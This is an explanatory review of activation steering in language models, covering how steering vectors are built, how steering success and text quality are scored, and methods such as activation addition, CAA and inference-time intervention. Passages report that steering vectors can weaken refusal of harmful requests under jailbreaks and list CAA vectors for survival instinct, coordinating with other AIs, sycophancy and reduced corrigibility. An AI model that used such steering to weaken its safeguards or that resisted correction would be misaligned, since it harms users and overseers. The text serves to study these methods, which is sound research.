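# Activation steering of language models: supervised and unsupervised vectors and the cost to text quality

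## Steering vectors and the kinds of supervision behind them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. A vector might make the text more cheerful or make the model refuse more requests. Some researchers obtain the vector by comparing texts that show a behaviour with texts that do not, some train it on examples of the output they want, and some pick it from a catalogue of directions that an algorithm found without a target behaviour. A vector strong enough to change the text reliably also tends to make the text worse, so it matters in practice whether more supervision, meaning more labelled information about the wanted behaviour, gives more control for the same loss of quality. Steering requires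 access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

### How a transformer passes activations along

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they generate text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. In Braun's example, the word "cat" becomes token number 1777, which has a vector such as (0.41, …, 0.97). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers that keep its length the same. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the process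 repeats.

What matters for steering is how one layer hands its result to the next. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result:

h after the layer = h before the layer + output of the layer

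Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width is hundreds of numbers in small models and can be tens of thousands in large ones. The activation, h, is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. This is why steering can work, since later layers process a vector added by a programmer in the same way as one added by an earlier layer.

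### The steering equation and the choices it leaves open

Steering replaces h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the push. Take a toy model whose activations have three entries. Suppose that the average activation is (2, 1, 0) on polite replies and (0, 1, 1) on rude ones. Subtracting gives v = (2, 0, −1). The middle entry drops out because the two groups have the same average there. If the current activation is h = (1, 2, 0) and α = 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 2, −0.5). Both v and h have length √5, so this push is half as long as h itself. With α = 2 the result would be (5, 2, −2), and the push would be twice as long as the activation it modifies, which can take h well outside anything that ordinary text produces. A negative α pushes towards rudeness.

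The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) use a validation set to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) first rescale most of their vectors to length one, then multiply them by a steering factor and by the largest activation they observed for the concept, so a coefficient of 3 is a different intervention in the two papers.

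Someone also has to choose the layer and the token positions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that studies mostly find steering strongest in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer worked best across six behaviours, including refusal and hallucination. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts how two well-known methods handle token positions. Activation addition takes one pair of prompts and adds the resulting vector at a single token position, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation.

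The source of the activations used to build v also matters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed only the source text and the position they read, and kept the ways of building and adding the vector fixed. They counted an output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rate was 47.6% with activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 19.8% with activations averaged over the tokens of an answer that already displayed it. Their explanation is that the useful signal is strongest when the model is about to produce the behaviour, and much weaker after it has done so. This complicates comparisons between methods, because a poor score may be due mostly to where the activations came from, not to the amount of supervision.

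### Why one fixed direction might fail

Adding the same v to every input makes sense only if the target concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and its best-known illustration comes from older word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because any failed case could be a feature that it doesn't cover. They propose stating the hypothesis for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish whether a linear readout can recover the feature from whether the model actually uses that direction to produce its output, which is what steering requires. A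 large share of the papers in their survey invoke the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it.

Braun seems about right that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but that some features are close enough to linear, over a useful range, for steering to work. Steering can still fail in several ways.

Some concepts do not lie along a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between days are meaningful by moving activations around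 the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle. If other concepts have this structure, steadily raising α may have almost no effect at first and then a sudden, large one.

Steering in a straight line can fail even for quantities that vary smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose next-token predictions form a bell curve over numbers, centred on 300 in one set of contexts and on 700 in another. Steering along the difference between the two average activations makes the bell curve far too wide by the time it centres on 500. This happens because the activations for intermediate centres lie along a curve, and the straight path cuts across it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) addresses the same problem by steering along a curved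 path.

Concepts also overlap, so steering along one moves others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably represents more concepts than that. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Gao and colleagues also argue that the side effects vary by input, so two vectors equally close to the ideal direction can have different results.

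The most general difficulty is that v is an average. Im and Li prove that the mean of the differences between paired activations minimises the average squared error in moving negative examples to their positive partners, but it need not be right for any particular example. If half the pairs differ by (2, 0) and half by (0, 2), the mean is (1, 1), which fits neither half. Consistent with this, Braun's experiments on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat found that vectors steered more reliably when the individual differences pointed in more similar directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that a CAA vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and traces the problem to a few directions along which tiny changes in v cause large and erratic swings.

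### From no labels to preference pairs

More supervision might help with some of these failures, for instance by finding a direction the model actually uses, but it cannot help where no single direction exists. We start with a method that uses no supervision, to show what supervision adds.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries out of many thousands. Its encoder turns h into a code z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, write the two steps and the training loss as

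z = f_enc(h), ĥ = f_dec(z)

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, which discourages the network from using many of them at once. β sets the balance between the two terms, and a very large β would leave the code empty and the reconstruction useless. He and colleagues use codes of about 16,000 entries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and about 32,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder multiplies each active entry by its own fixed vector and adds up the results. An SAE feature is one entry together with its decoder vector, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) treats the full set of decoder vectors as a dictionary of possible steering vectors. Training requires no behaviour labels. Another language model usually writes the feature descriptions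 afterwards, and a user who wants to steer looks for a description that fits.

A method can use labels for that last step alone. Wu and colleagues test a variant, SAE-A, that uses 144 labelled examples of a concept to select the feature whose activation best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. SAE-A uses the labels only to choose among existing directions, without changing them.

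With class labels, one can also compute a new direction by formula, without training. Difference in means, for example, subtracts the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. CAA does this with paired texts.

A linear probe uses the same labels to train a classifier. Training finds a vector w such that h·w, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, predicts whether the activation h came from a positive example. This w then serves as the steering vector. Because w is trained only to separate activations, and not on what the model writes when steered along it, w can predict a feature without being a direction the model uses to express that feature.

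Gradient training on target responses does check. Given a prompt x and a wanted response y₁, …, yₙ, it searches for the v that maximises

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + v)

that is, the probability of the response when the model runs with v added. The model's own weights stay fixed and only v changes. The earliest steering vectors came from training of this kind: Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fitted one vector per sentence to the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly when they added the vectors at its middle layers. They then subtracted average vectors to flip the sentiment of reviews, and called this "fully unsupervised" although it used 100 labelled sentences per class.

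Preference pairs also record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Training on them raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Steering Geometry* (2026) explains that BiPO, one such method, trains a single vector to work in both directions, so that reversing its sign reverses the behaviour.

A method can also combine these grades of supervision. He et al. start from an SAE trained without labels, use labelled examples to select some of its entries, and then train a steering vector restricted to those entries.

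### Where researchers draw the line

The word "supervised" could apply from several of these points onwards, so authors use it differently. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) counts linear probes and differences between group means as supervised. It counts principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, as unsupervised, even though it often applies PCA to pairs of texts that differ mainly in the target concept. By contrast, He and colleagues use CAA as a baseline for their supervised method and write that many existing approaches "often fail to leverage supervision". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts methods by whether they involve optimisation.

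| How the vector is found | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, chosen by description | unsupervised | optimization-free |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | outside the supervised group | optimization-free |
| PCA on positive examples | in the supervised group, but "unsupervised" in the results | optimization-free |
| Difference in means | supervised | optimization-free |
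| Linear probe | supervised | directly optimized |
| Training on target responses | supervised | directly optimized |
| Training on preference pairs | not tested | directly optimized |

The disagreement over difference in means matters most because so many experiments use it as the baseline. Like a linear probe, it needs a label for every example, but it has no training loss. When a trained vector beats CAA, which uses difference in means, both methods used labels, so the result is evidence of what training adds to them. Measuring what the labels themselves contribute requires comparing difference in means with a direction found without labels.

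## How steering success and text quality are scored

Comparing steering methods requires measuring both how much of the target behaviour the output shows and how much the steering has damaged the text. Neither has a standard measure. Several common quality measures also fail on the kinds of text that strong steering tends to produce, so the choice of measure can determine which method appears better.

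### Measuring the target behaviour

The test that takes the least compute doesn't require the model to write any text. Im and Li give Llama 2 7B Chat a question with two lettered answers, one of which matches the target behaviour, and record the probability of the matching letter. They also report accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks that letter. The probability can shift without changing any answers, so it detects weak effects that accuracy misses. The two can also differ a lot, as with a vector for self-awareness, where accuracy was 80% but the average probability was 65%. Some researchers convert such probabilities into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which makes changes near 0 and 1 easier to see.

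*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test to check that its conclusions do not rest entirely on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score outputs. But each answer is a single letter, which is weak evidence about the quality of longer text. A vector could make the right letter more likely and still ruin the model's writing.

For open-ended text, most researchers use an LLM judge and report either an average score or a success rate, which is the share of outputs that the judge marks as showing the target. Both measures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Wu and colleagues tell their judge to look only for the concept and to disregard grammar and logic, so a jumble of words about bridges could get full marks for the concept "bridges". In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), an output gets the top mark only if it clearly shows the behaviour and is fluent, so a fall in the score could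 mean either weaker behaviour or worse writing. Because judges' instructions differ, success rates from two papers are hard to compare, even when both steer towards the same behaviour.

### Statistics computed from the text

Suppose that someone asks how to descale a kettle, and that a model steered in three different ways gives these three answers:

- Useful: "Boil equal parts water and vinegar in the kettle, then rinse it."
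- Senseless: "Marble treaties whisper beneath seventeen orange algebras while dentists harvest polite thunder."
- Repetitive: "Pour in vinegar. Pour in vinegar. Pour in vinegar. Pour in vinegar."

Each answer has twelve words. Counting every word as one token gives these figures:

| | Useful | Senseless | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Token entropy | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
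| Repeated three-word sequences | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Token entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's share of the output. It is high when the output spreads evenly over many different tokens. Some papers use the same name for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures the model's uncertainty. The repetition figure is the share of three-word sequences in the answer that have already occurred in it.

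A fourth statistic, MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity), is the average number of consecutive words in a text before the ratio of different words to total words drops below a threshold, usually 0.72. It depends less on text length than a count of different words does. The repetitive answer drops below the threshold at its fifth word, and the other two never do. In practice, MTLD needs much longer texts than these.

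All four statistics identify the repetitive answer, but none of them distinguish the useful answer from the senseless one. High lexical diversity is evidence against repetitive loops, but it doesn't measure whether the text makes sense.

Perplexity takes account of word order and context. A language model reads the output and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and then

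perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The senseless answer would have a very high perplexity, so perplexity detects a problem that lexical diversity misses. Of the two measures, only lexical diversity detects the problem with the repetitive answer. Its perplexity is low because a language model can predict the rest almost perfectly after a sentence or two.

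Perplexity alone can rank a model that repeats itself above one that stays coherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports perplexity at steering coefficients of 0.005 and 0.05. At the higher coefficient, perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and from 39.8 to 25.1 in the base version, because the output had collapsed into repeated words such as "contentment contentment". In GPT-2 it rose from 29.8 to 52.1, although the text stayed coherent.

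Successful steering can also raise perplexity without making the text worse. An unsteered model assigns low probability to a frightened reply to a neutral question, even if the reply is well written. Reporting repetition alongside perplexity helps, and *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this. When its method steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text, both measures rose as it applied the vector to more tokens, which is better evidence of damage than a rise in either alone.

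### Judged quality and capability benchmarks

LLM judges can assess meaning, so many researchers also use them to score text quality. A fluency score measures how well formed the language is. Wu and colleagues tell their judge to ignore relevance and completeness when scoring fluency, so a well-written answer to a different question can get the top score.

Papers define coherence differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores it from 0 to 100 and defines it as fluency, structure and grammaticality, which is close to what other papers call fluency. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale, but its judge gives 100 if the model clearly understood the question and shows no confusion, 50 if it rambles, and 0 if the output is not valid English. An answer can be completely wrong and still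 score 100. The two papers' coherence scores are therefore not comparable, and neither measures accuracy.

The disorder rate is the share of outputs that a judge considers incoherent, repetitive, contradictory or off-task. It can distinguish models with the same average coherence. A mean of 80 could come from outputs that all score 80, or from a model that writes perfectly four times out of five and incoherently the fifth. The disorder rate misses mild deterioration that stays above the judge's threshold, and it combines failures with different causes. It also needs to be compared with the unsteered model's rate, since unsteered models sometimes ramble too.

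Capability benchmarks test whether the steered model can still do unrelated tasks. Common choices are MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). These benchmarks can detect severe damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a vector trained on target responses, and the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33%. But benchmark scores can also stay almost the same when the model's ordinary writing becomes much worse.

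### When coherence collapses and the benchmarks hold

*Steering at the Source* has the clearest evidence of this. Izawa and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically defeatist). For each persona they used five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. They ran 20 questions under every prompt and computed a difference-in-means vector from the answers, then added or subtracted it at every token of new answers. Each test used 20 new questions under the same ten prompts, for 200 answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs.

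Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when they added the vector to amplify a trait than when they subtracted it to suppress one. With subtraction, coherence declined only at coefficients larger than suppression required. This held for all six personas in both models. Their explanation is that suppression moves the model towards its usual neutral style, while amplification pushes it towards text it would hardly ever produce.

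The other measures mostly missed this:

- MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where the text had already disintegrated.
- Perplexity in Qwen rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence suffered much more in one of them. In Llama it followed coherence more closely, but not exactly.
- IFEval scores declined modestly, and only at larger coefficients than those at which coherence collapsed.

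The MMLU result is probably due to the test's format. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so errors cannot build up from token to token as they do in a long reply.

Izawa and colleagues also print sample answers from Qwen with their scores. In these samples the system prompt already asks for the trait, and the vector adds to it:

| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
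|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

These are illustrations, not averages. At α = 1.5 the humorous answer, which is supposed to explain recycling, trails off into strings of "like" and "no". The judge still gave it 86.9 for humour, so a success rate based on the trait score alone would count it as a success. The amount of coherence lost for a given gain in the trait also varies. Raising α from 0 to 1.0 adds 3 points of humour and lowers coherence by 33, whereas for the defeatist persona it adds 35 points to the trait score and lowers coherence by 19.

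The judge's instructions reserve the top coherence score for answers with no hallucinations, so part of the measured coherence loss for the hallucination persona may come from the trait itself.

Their remedy is to steer a smaller part of the model. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and in both models they found three heads in a single layer that contribute most to persona style. They compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream, using the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more. Steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. On the more cautious of two versions of this score, steering the heads instead of the residual stream raised the score for adding humour from 10.7 to 40.8 on Qwen and from 5.5 to 47.1 on Llama. The score for adding evil on Qwen rose only from 2.0 to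 2.3, so the remedy seems to work better for style than for harmful intent.

### AxBench's combined score

It is tempting to combine effect and quality in a single number. The best-known attempt is from AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark for comparing steering methods. A judge gives each output three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: C for the presence of the concept, I for relevance to the instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

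score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of (1, 2, 2) give 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and (1, 1, 1) gives 1. Ratings of (2, 2, 0) give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. A method therefore cannot make up for unreadable text by expressing the concept strongly.

Wu and colleagues arrived at three separate ratings by trial and error. When they asked for one overall rating, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well with fragments that related to both the concept and the instruction but made no sense to a human reader. The ratings also improved considerably when the judge had to write an explanation first.

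The score doesn't capture some failures. The relevance rating covers only the topic, so a false answer about the right subject can score 2. Outputs stop at 128 tokens, so the score misses text that would degenerate later. The average also doesn't show how outputs failed. A mean of 0.5 could come from half the outputs scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from a third scoring 1.5 and the rest 0, and the zeros could come from a missing concept or broken text. It is better to also report the three ratings separately.

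One of AxBench's sample outputs has ratings that don't match its text. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The strongly steered response is about sunshine, picnics and laughter and never mentions evolution. Wu and colleagues caption it as fluent but irrelevant, yet the printed ratings are 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency. The sample before it has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

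### Comparing methods at equal quality

Suppose method A has a success rate of 70% with a coherence of 60, and method B has 55% with a coherence of 85. These figures don't show which method is better, because A may just be steering more strongly. If lowering A's coefficient raises its coherence to 85 but reduces its success rate to 45%, then B is better at that level of coherence. B could still be worse at a coherence of 60. Using the same coefficient for both methods would not ensure a fair comparison, because their vectors may differ in length.

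The solution is to run each method at many coefficients and plot the target effect against quality. This gives a trade-off curve for each method. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, it gives more control for the same loss of quality. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much loss is acceptable. Yang and colleagues plot these curves for the adjustable methods they test, except those whose target effect never reaches 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. They stop each curve where the effect peaks, since steering harder beyond that point lowers quality without increasing the effect.

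Izawa and colleagues reduce a curve to one number, the average trait score above a coherence of 80. This is convenient, but the result depends on the choice of 80. A frontier also depends on which coefficients the researchers tried. A coarse grid of coefficients can miss a method's best setting, and a method with more settings has more chances to score well by chance.

Luck matters most when researchers report only each method's best coefficient. For example, suppose a method's true success rate is 50% at each of 14 coefficients, and each coefficient is tested on five prompts. If the results are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one coefficient succeeds on four or more prompts. Reporting only that coefficient's score would make the method's success rate look like 80% or more, but on new prompts the same coefficient would succeed 50% of the time on average.

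Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the ten instructions for each concept into two halves, choosing among 14 coefficients on one half and reporting the score on the other. Im and Li likewise test on data separate from their validation set. The split matters especially in comparisons with prompting, which has no coefficient to tune and so can't benefit from a lucky choice. For some tests, Yang and colleagues choose a coefficient on the same prompts they evaluate, and they acknowledge that this may be optimistic. The bias is probably small, because they pick one coefficient per method for all concepts rather than one for each concept.

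### Changing only the target property

A steered model can write perfectly good text and still behave differently in ways that nobody intended. Goyal and Daumé separate efficacy, whether steering changes the target property, from specificity, whether it changes only that property. They divide specificity into three parts, which they test on overrefusal, the tendency of some models to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play:

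- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.
- Control specificity: the model keeps closely related behaviour that should not change, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity: that related behaviour survives unusual inputs, in this case harmful requests combined with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safety training.

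Goyal and Daumé tried five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and designed or adapted each method to preserve refusal of harmful requests. On the largest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all five reduced overrefusal on the main test set. The safety score on plain harmful requests started at 0.97 and fell by at most 0.10. With jailbreaks, it started at 0.55 and fell by 0.19 to 0.30. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. Most of these vectors would have passed the usual checks. In their survey of twelve earlier papers, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

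AxBench is one of the evaluations that test only general specificity. Its tasks require a model to work an arbitrary concept into its answer even where the concept doesn't fit, and Goyal and Daumé object that this leaves no clear definition of what steering should preserve. Yang and colleagues test more broadly, covering social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and report each side effect as a change from the unsteered model on the same prompts. *AutoLexSteer* uses a simpler check that almost any study could add. It scores the target behaviour both on prompts where the behaviour is relevant and on prompts where it is not. A refusal vector, for example, should raise the score on the relevant prompts and leave it low on the others.

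### How well judges agree with people

Much of this evidence depends on LLM judges, and relatively few steering papers compare them with human readers. Izawa and colleagues showed three people pairs of outputs and asked which had more of the trait, or which was more coherent. The people agreed with the judge on 92.8% of trait comparisons and 91.7% of coherence comparisons, where guessing would have given 50%. The test was easy because the judge had scored one output in each pair above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. It shows that the judge can distinguish working text from collapsed text, but not that it can distinguish a score of 75 from one of 85. Averaging over many outputs would reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as one toward a certain style.

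The largest human study is by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Human and automatic ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985, so the automatic rating was a good substitute for human ratings only in some conditions. The automatic ratings came from the same model that wrote the text. People clearly noticed the steering for disgust and fear but barely noticed it for surprise, which suggests that success in steering towards one emotion does not reliably predict success with another.

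Agreement between two automatic scorers is weaker evidence because both can make the same mistake, but comparing them can reveal differences. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge and a separate classifier agreed on 94.9% of 45,200 responses to harmful requests. This figure overstates their reliability because both labeled about nine in ten responses harmless, and two scorers assigning labels at random at those rates would agree about 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. On harmless requests, the judge counted 46.3% of responses as refusals, while a search for stock refusal phrases counted 34.4% of the same responses.

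Model judges may also pick a winner too often. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, asked two people and GPT-4 which of two responses better reflected a range of values. The people declared more ties than GPT-4 did, including 30% in the comparison with the closest competitor. The responses were composed from steered drafts and were not themselves steered, so the evidence is indirect, but it is a reason for caution when a judge favors one steering method over another by a small margin.

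## Vectors computed from contrasting examples

Between June and December 2023, researchers published four methods for computing a steering vector from texts that differ in a target property. All four record a model's activations on the texts and derive the vector from those activations, without tuning it on the steered model's output. The methods can produce very different vectors from the same examples.

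### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

The simplest method, activation addition, uses a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, apply it in four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
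3. At each token position, subtract the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation and multiply the result by α.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add these differences at the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the model continue writing.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, this pair turned a hostile continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of continuations that mention weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The printed examples show the method at its best, because Turner and colleagues searched for prompt pairs that worked and showed the most convincing of three outputs. They also printed failures. Subtracting a blank prompt instead of "Hate" left the continuation as hostile as before, and a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken grammar. Three of the vectors that worked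 on GPT-2-XL, including one for anger, failed on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1.

A larger test measured the loss of text quality. The models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and another language model computed the perplexity of the continuations. When the "Love" minus "Hate" vector steered Llama 3 8B from negative to positive, the share of positive continuations rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. Perplexity rose from 6.1 to 15.2, and the similarity between continuation and prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.28. With OPT, an older model with 6.7 billion parameters, the share rose from 44.5% to 56.4% and perplexity from 9.4 to 21.0. Part of the increase in perplexity comes from the change of sentiment, not from worse writing.

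Turner and colleagues also report much lower perplexity than several competing methods, but the comparison isn't fair. They sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to 30% of the total probability, which lowers perplexity by itself. The published figures for the other methods came from sampling over all tokens.

The added vectors were surprisingly large. At a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it modified. Even random vectors of that length left the text about as coherent as before, probably because the method changes only the first few positions of the prompt and the model can still process the rest normally. When Turner and colleagues modified the last position instead, the syntax reliably broke.

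A single pair has an obvious weakness, which is that "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and the vector includes every difference. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built each pair from a multiple-choice question with two options. Both texts contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. They recorded the activation h at that letter and computed

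v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, other letter)]

where N is the number of questions. During generation they added αv at every position after the user's prompt.

Subtracting the activations within each pair largely cancels out the question. The answer letters cancel out only when these differences are averaged across pairs, and only if the matching answer is A as often as B. If it were A in 70% of questions, the vector would contain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference between the activations for A and B. On a test with the same imbalance, a preference for the letter A would then look like successful steering.

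Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the average probability the larger model assigned to the matching letter, and GPT-4's ratings, out of 10, of how strongly the smaller model's written answers showed the behaviour. Each cell lists the results for α = −1, 0 and 1.

| Behaviour | Matching letter, 13B | Written answers, 7B |
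|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
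| Refusal | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

In most rows, adding the vector strengthened the behaviour and subtracting it weakened the behaviour, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic letter. The refusal vector changed the larger model's letter answers a lot but had almost no effect on the smaller model's written answers.

The evidence on text quality is limited. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients made the writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they used only coefficients that kept it acceptable. They didn't publish a trade-off curve. They also tested the 13B model on MMLU questions reduced to two options. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and, depending on the vector, 0.59 to 0.65 at α = 1 and 0.57 to 0.64 at α = −1. They conclude that steering has no significant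 effect on capabilities. But guessing would give 0.5, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance, and the worst vector removed nearly half of that. Some of the variation may be noise, since the test had only 570 questions.

They also fine-tuned the 7B model's weights on the same questions. At α = 1, fine-tuning towards a behaviour produced higher scores on written answers than steering for five of the seven behaviours. Steering did better on sycophancy and on preferring immediate rewards. Both methods used the same labels, which suggests that fine-tuning can make more use of them. The comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning harms text quality more than steering does, because it has no quality scores for either method.

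### Steering the heads where a probe works best

CAA adds its vector to the whole residual stream, whereas inference-time intervention, published six months earlier, adds a separate vector to the output of each of a few dozen attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues developed the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make LLaMA 7B more truthful. They used data from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers.

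For every attention head, they recorded its output at the last token of each question and answer, and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out data. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. During generation, each of these heads' outputs x becomes

x + ασθ

where θ is a truthful direction of length one and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. Scaling by σ makes α comparable across heads. After trying a range of values on a small part of the data, they settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

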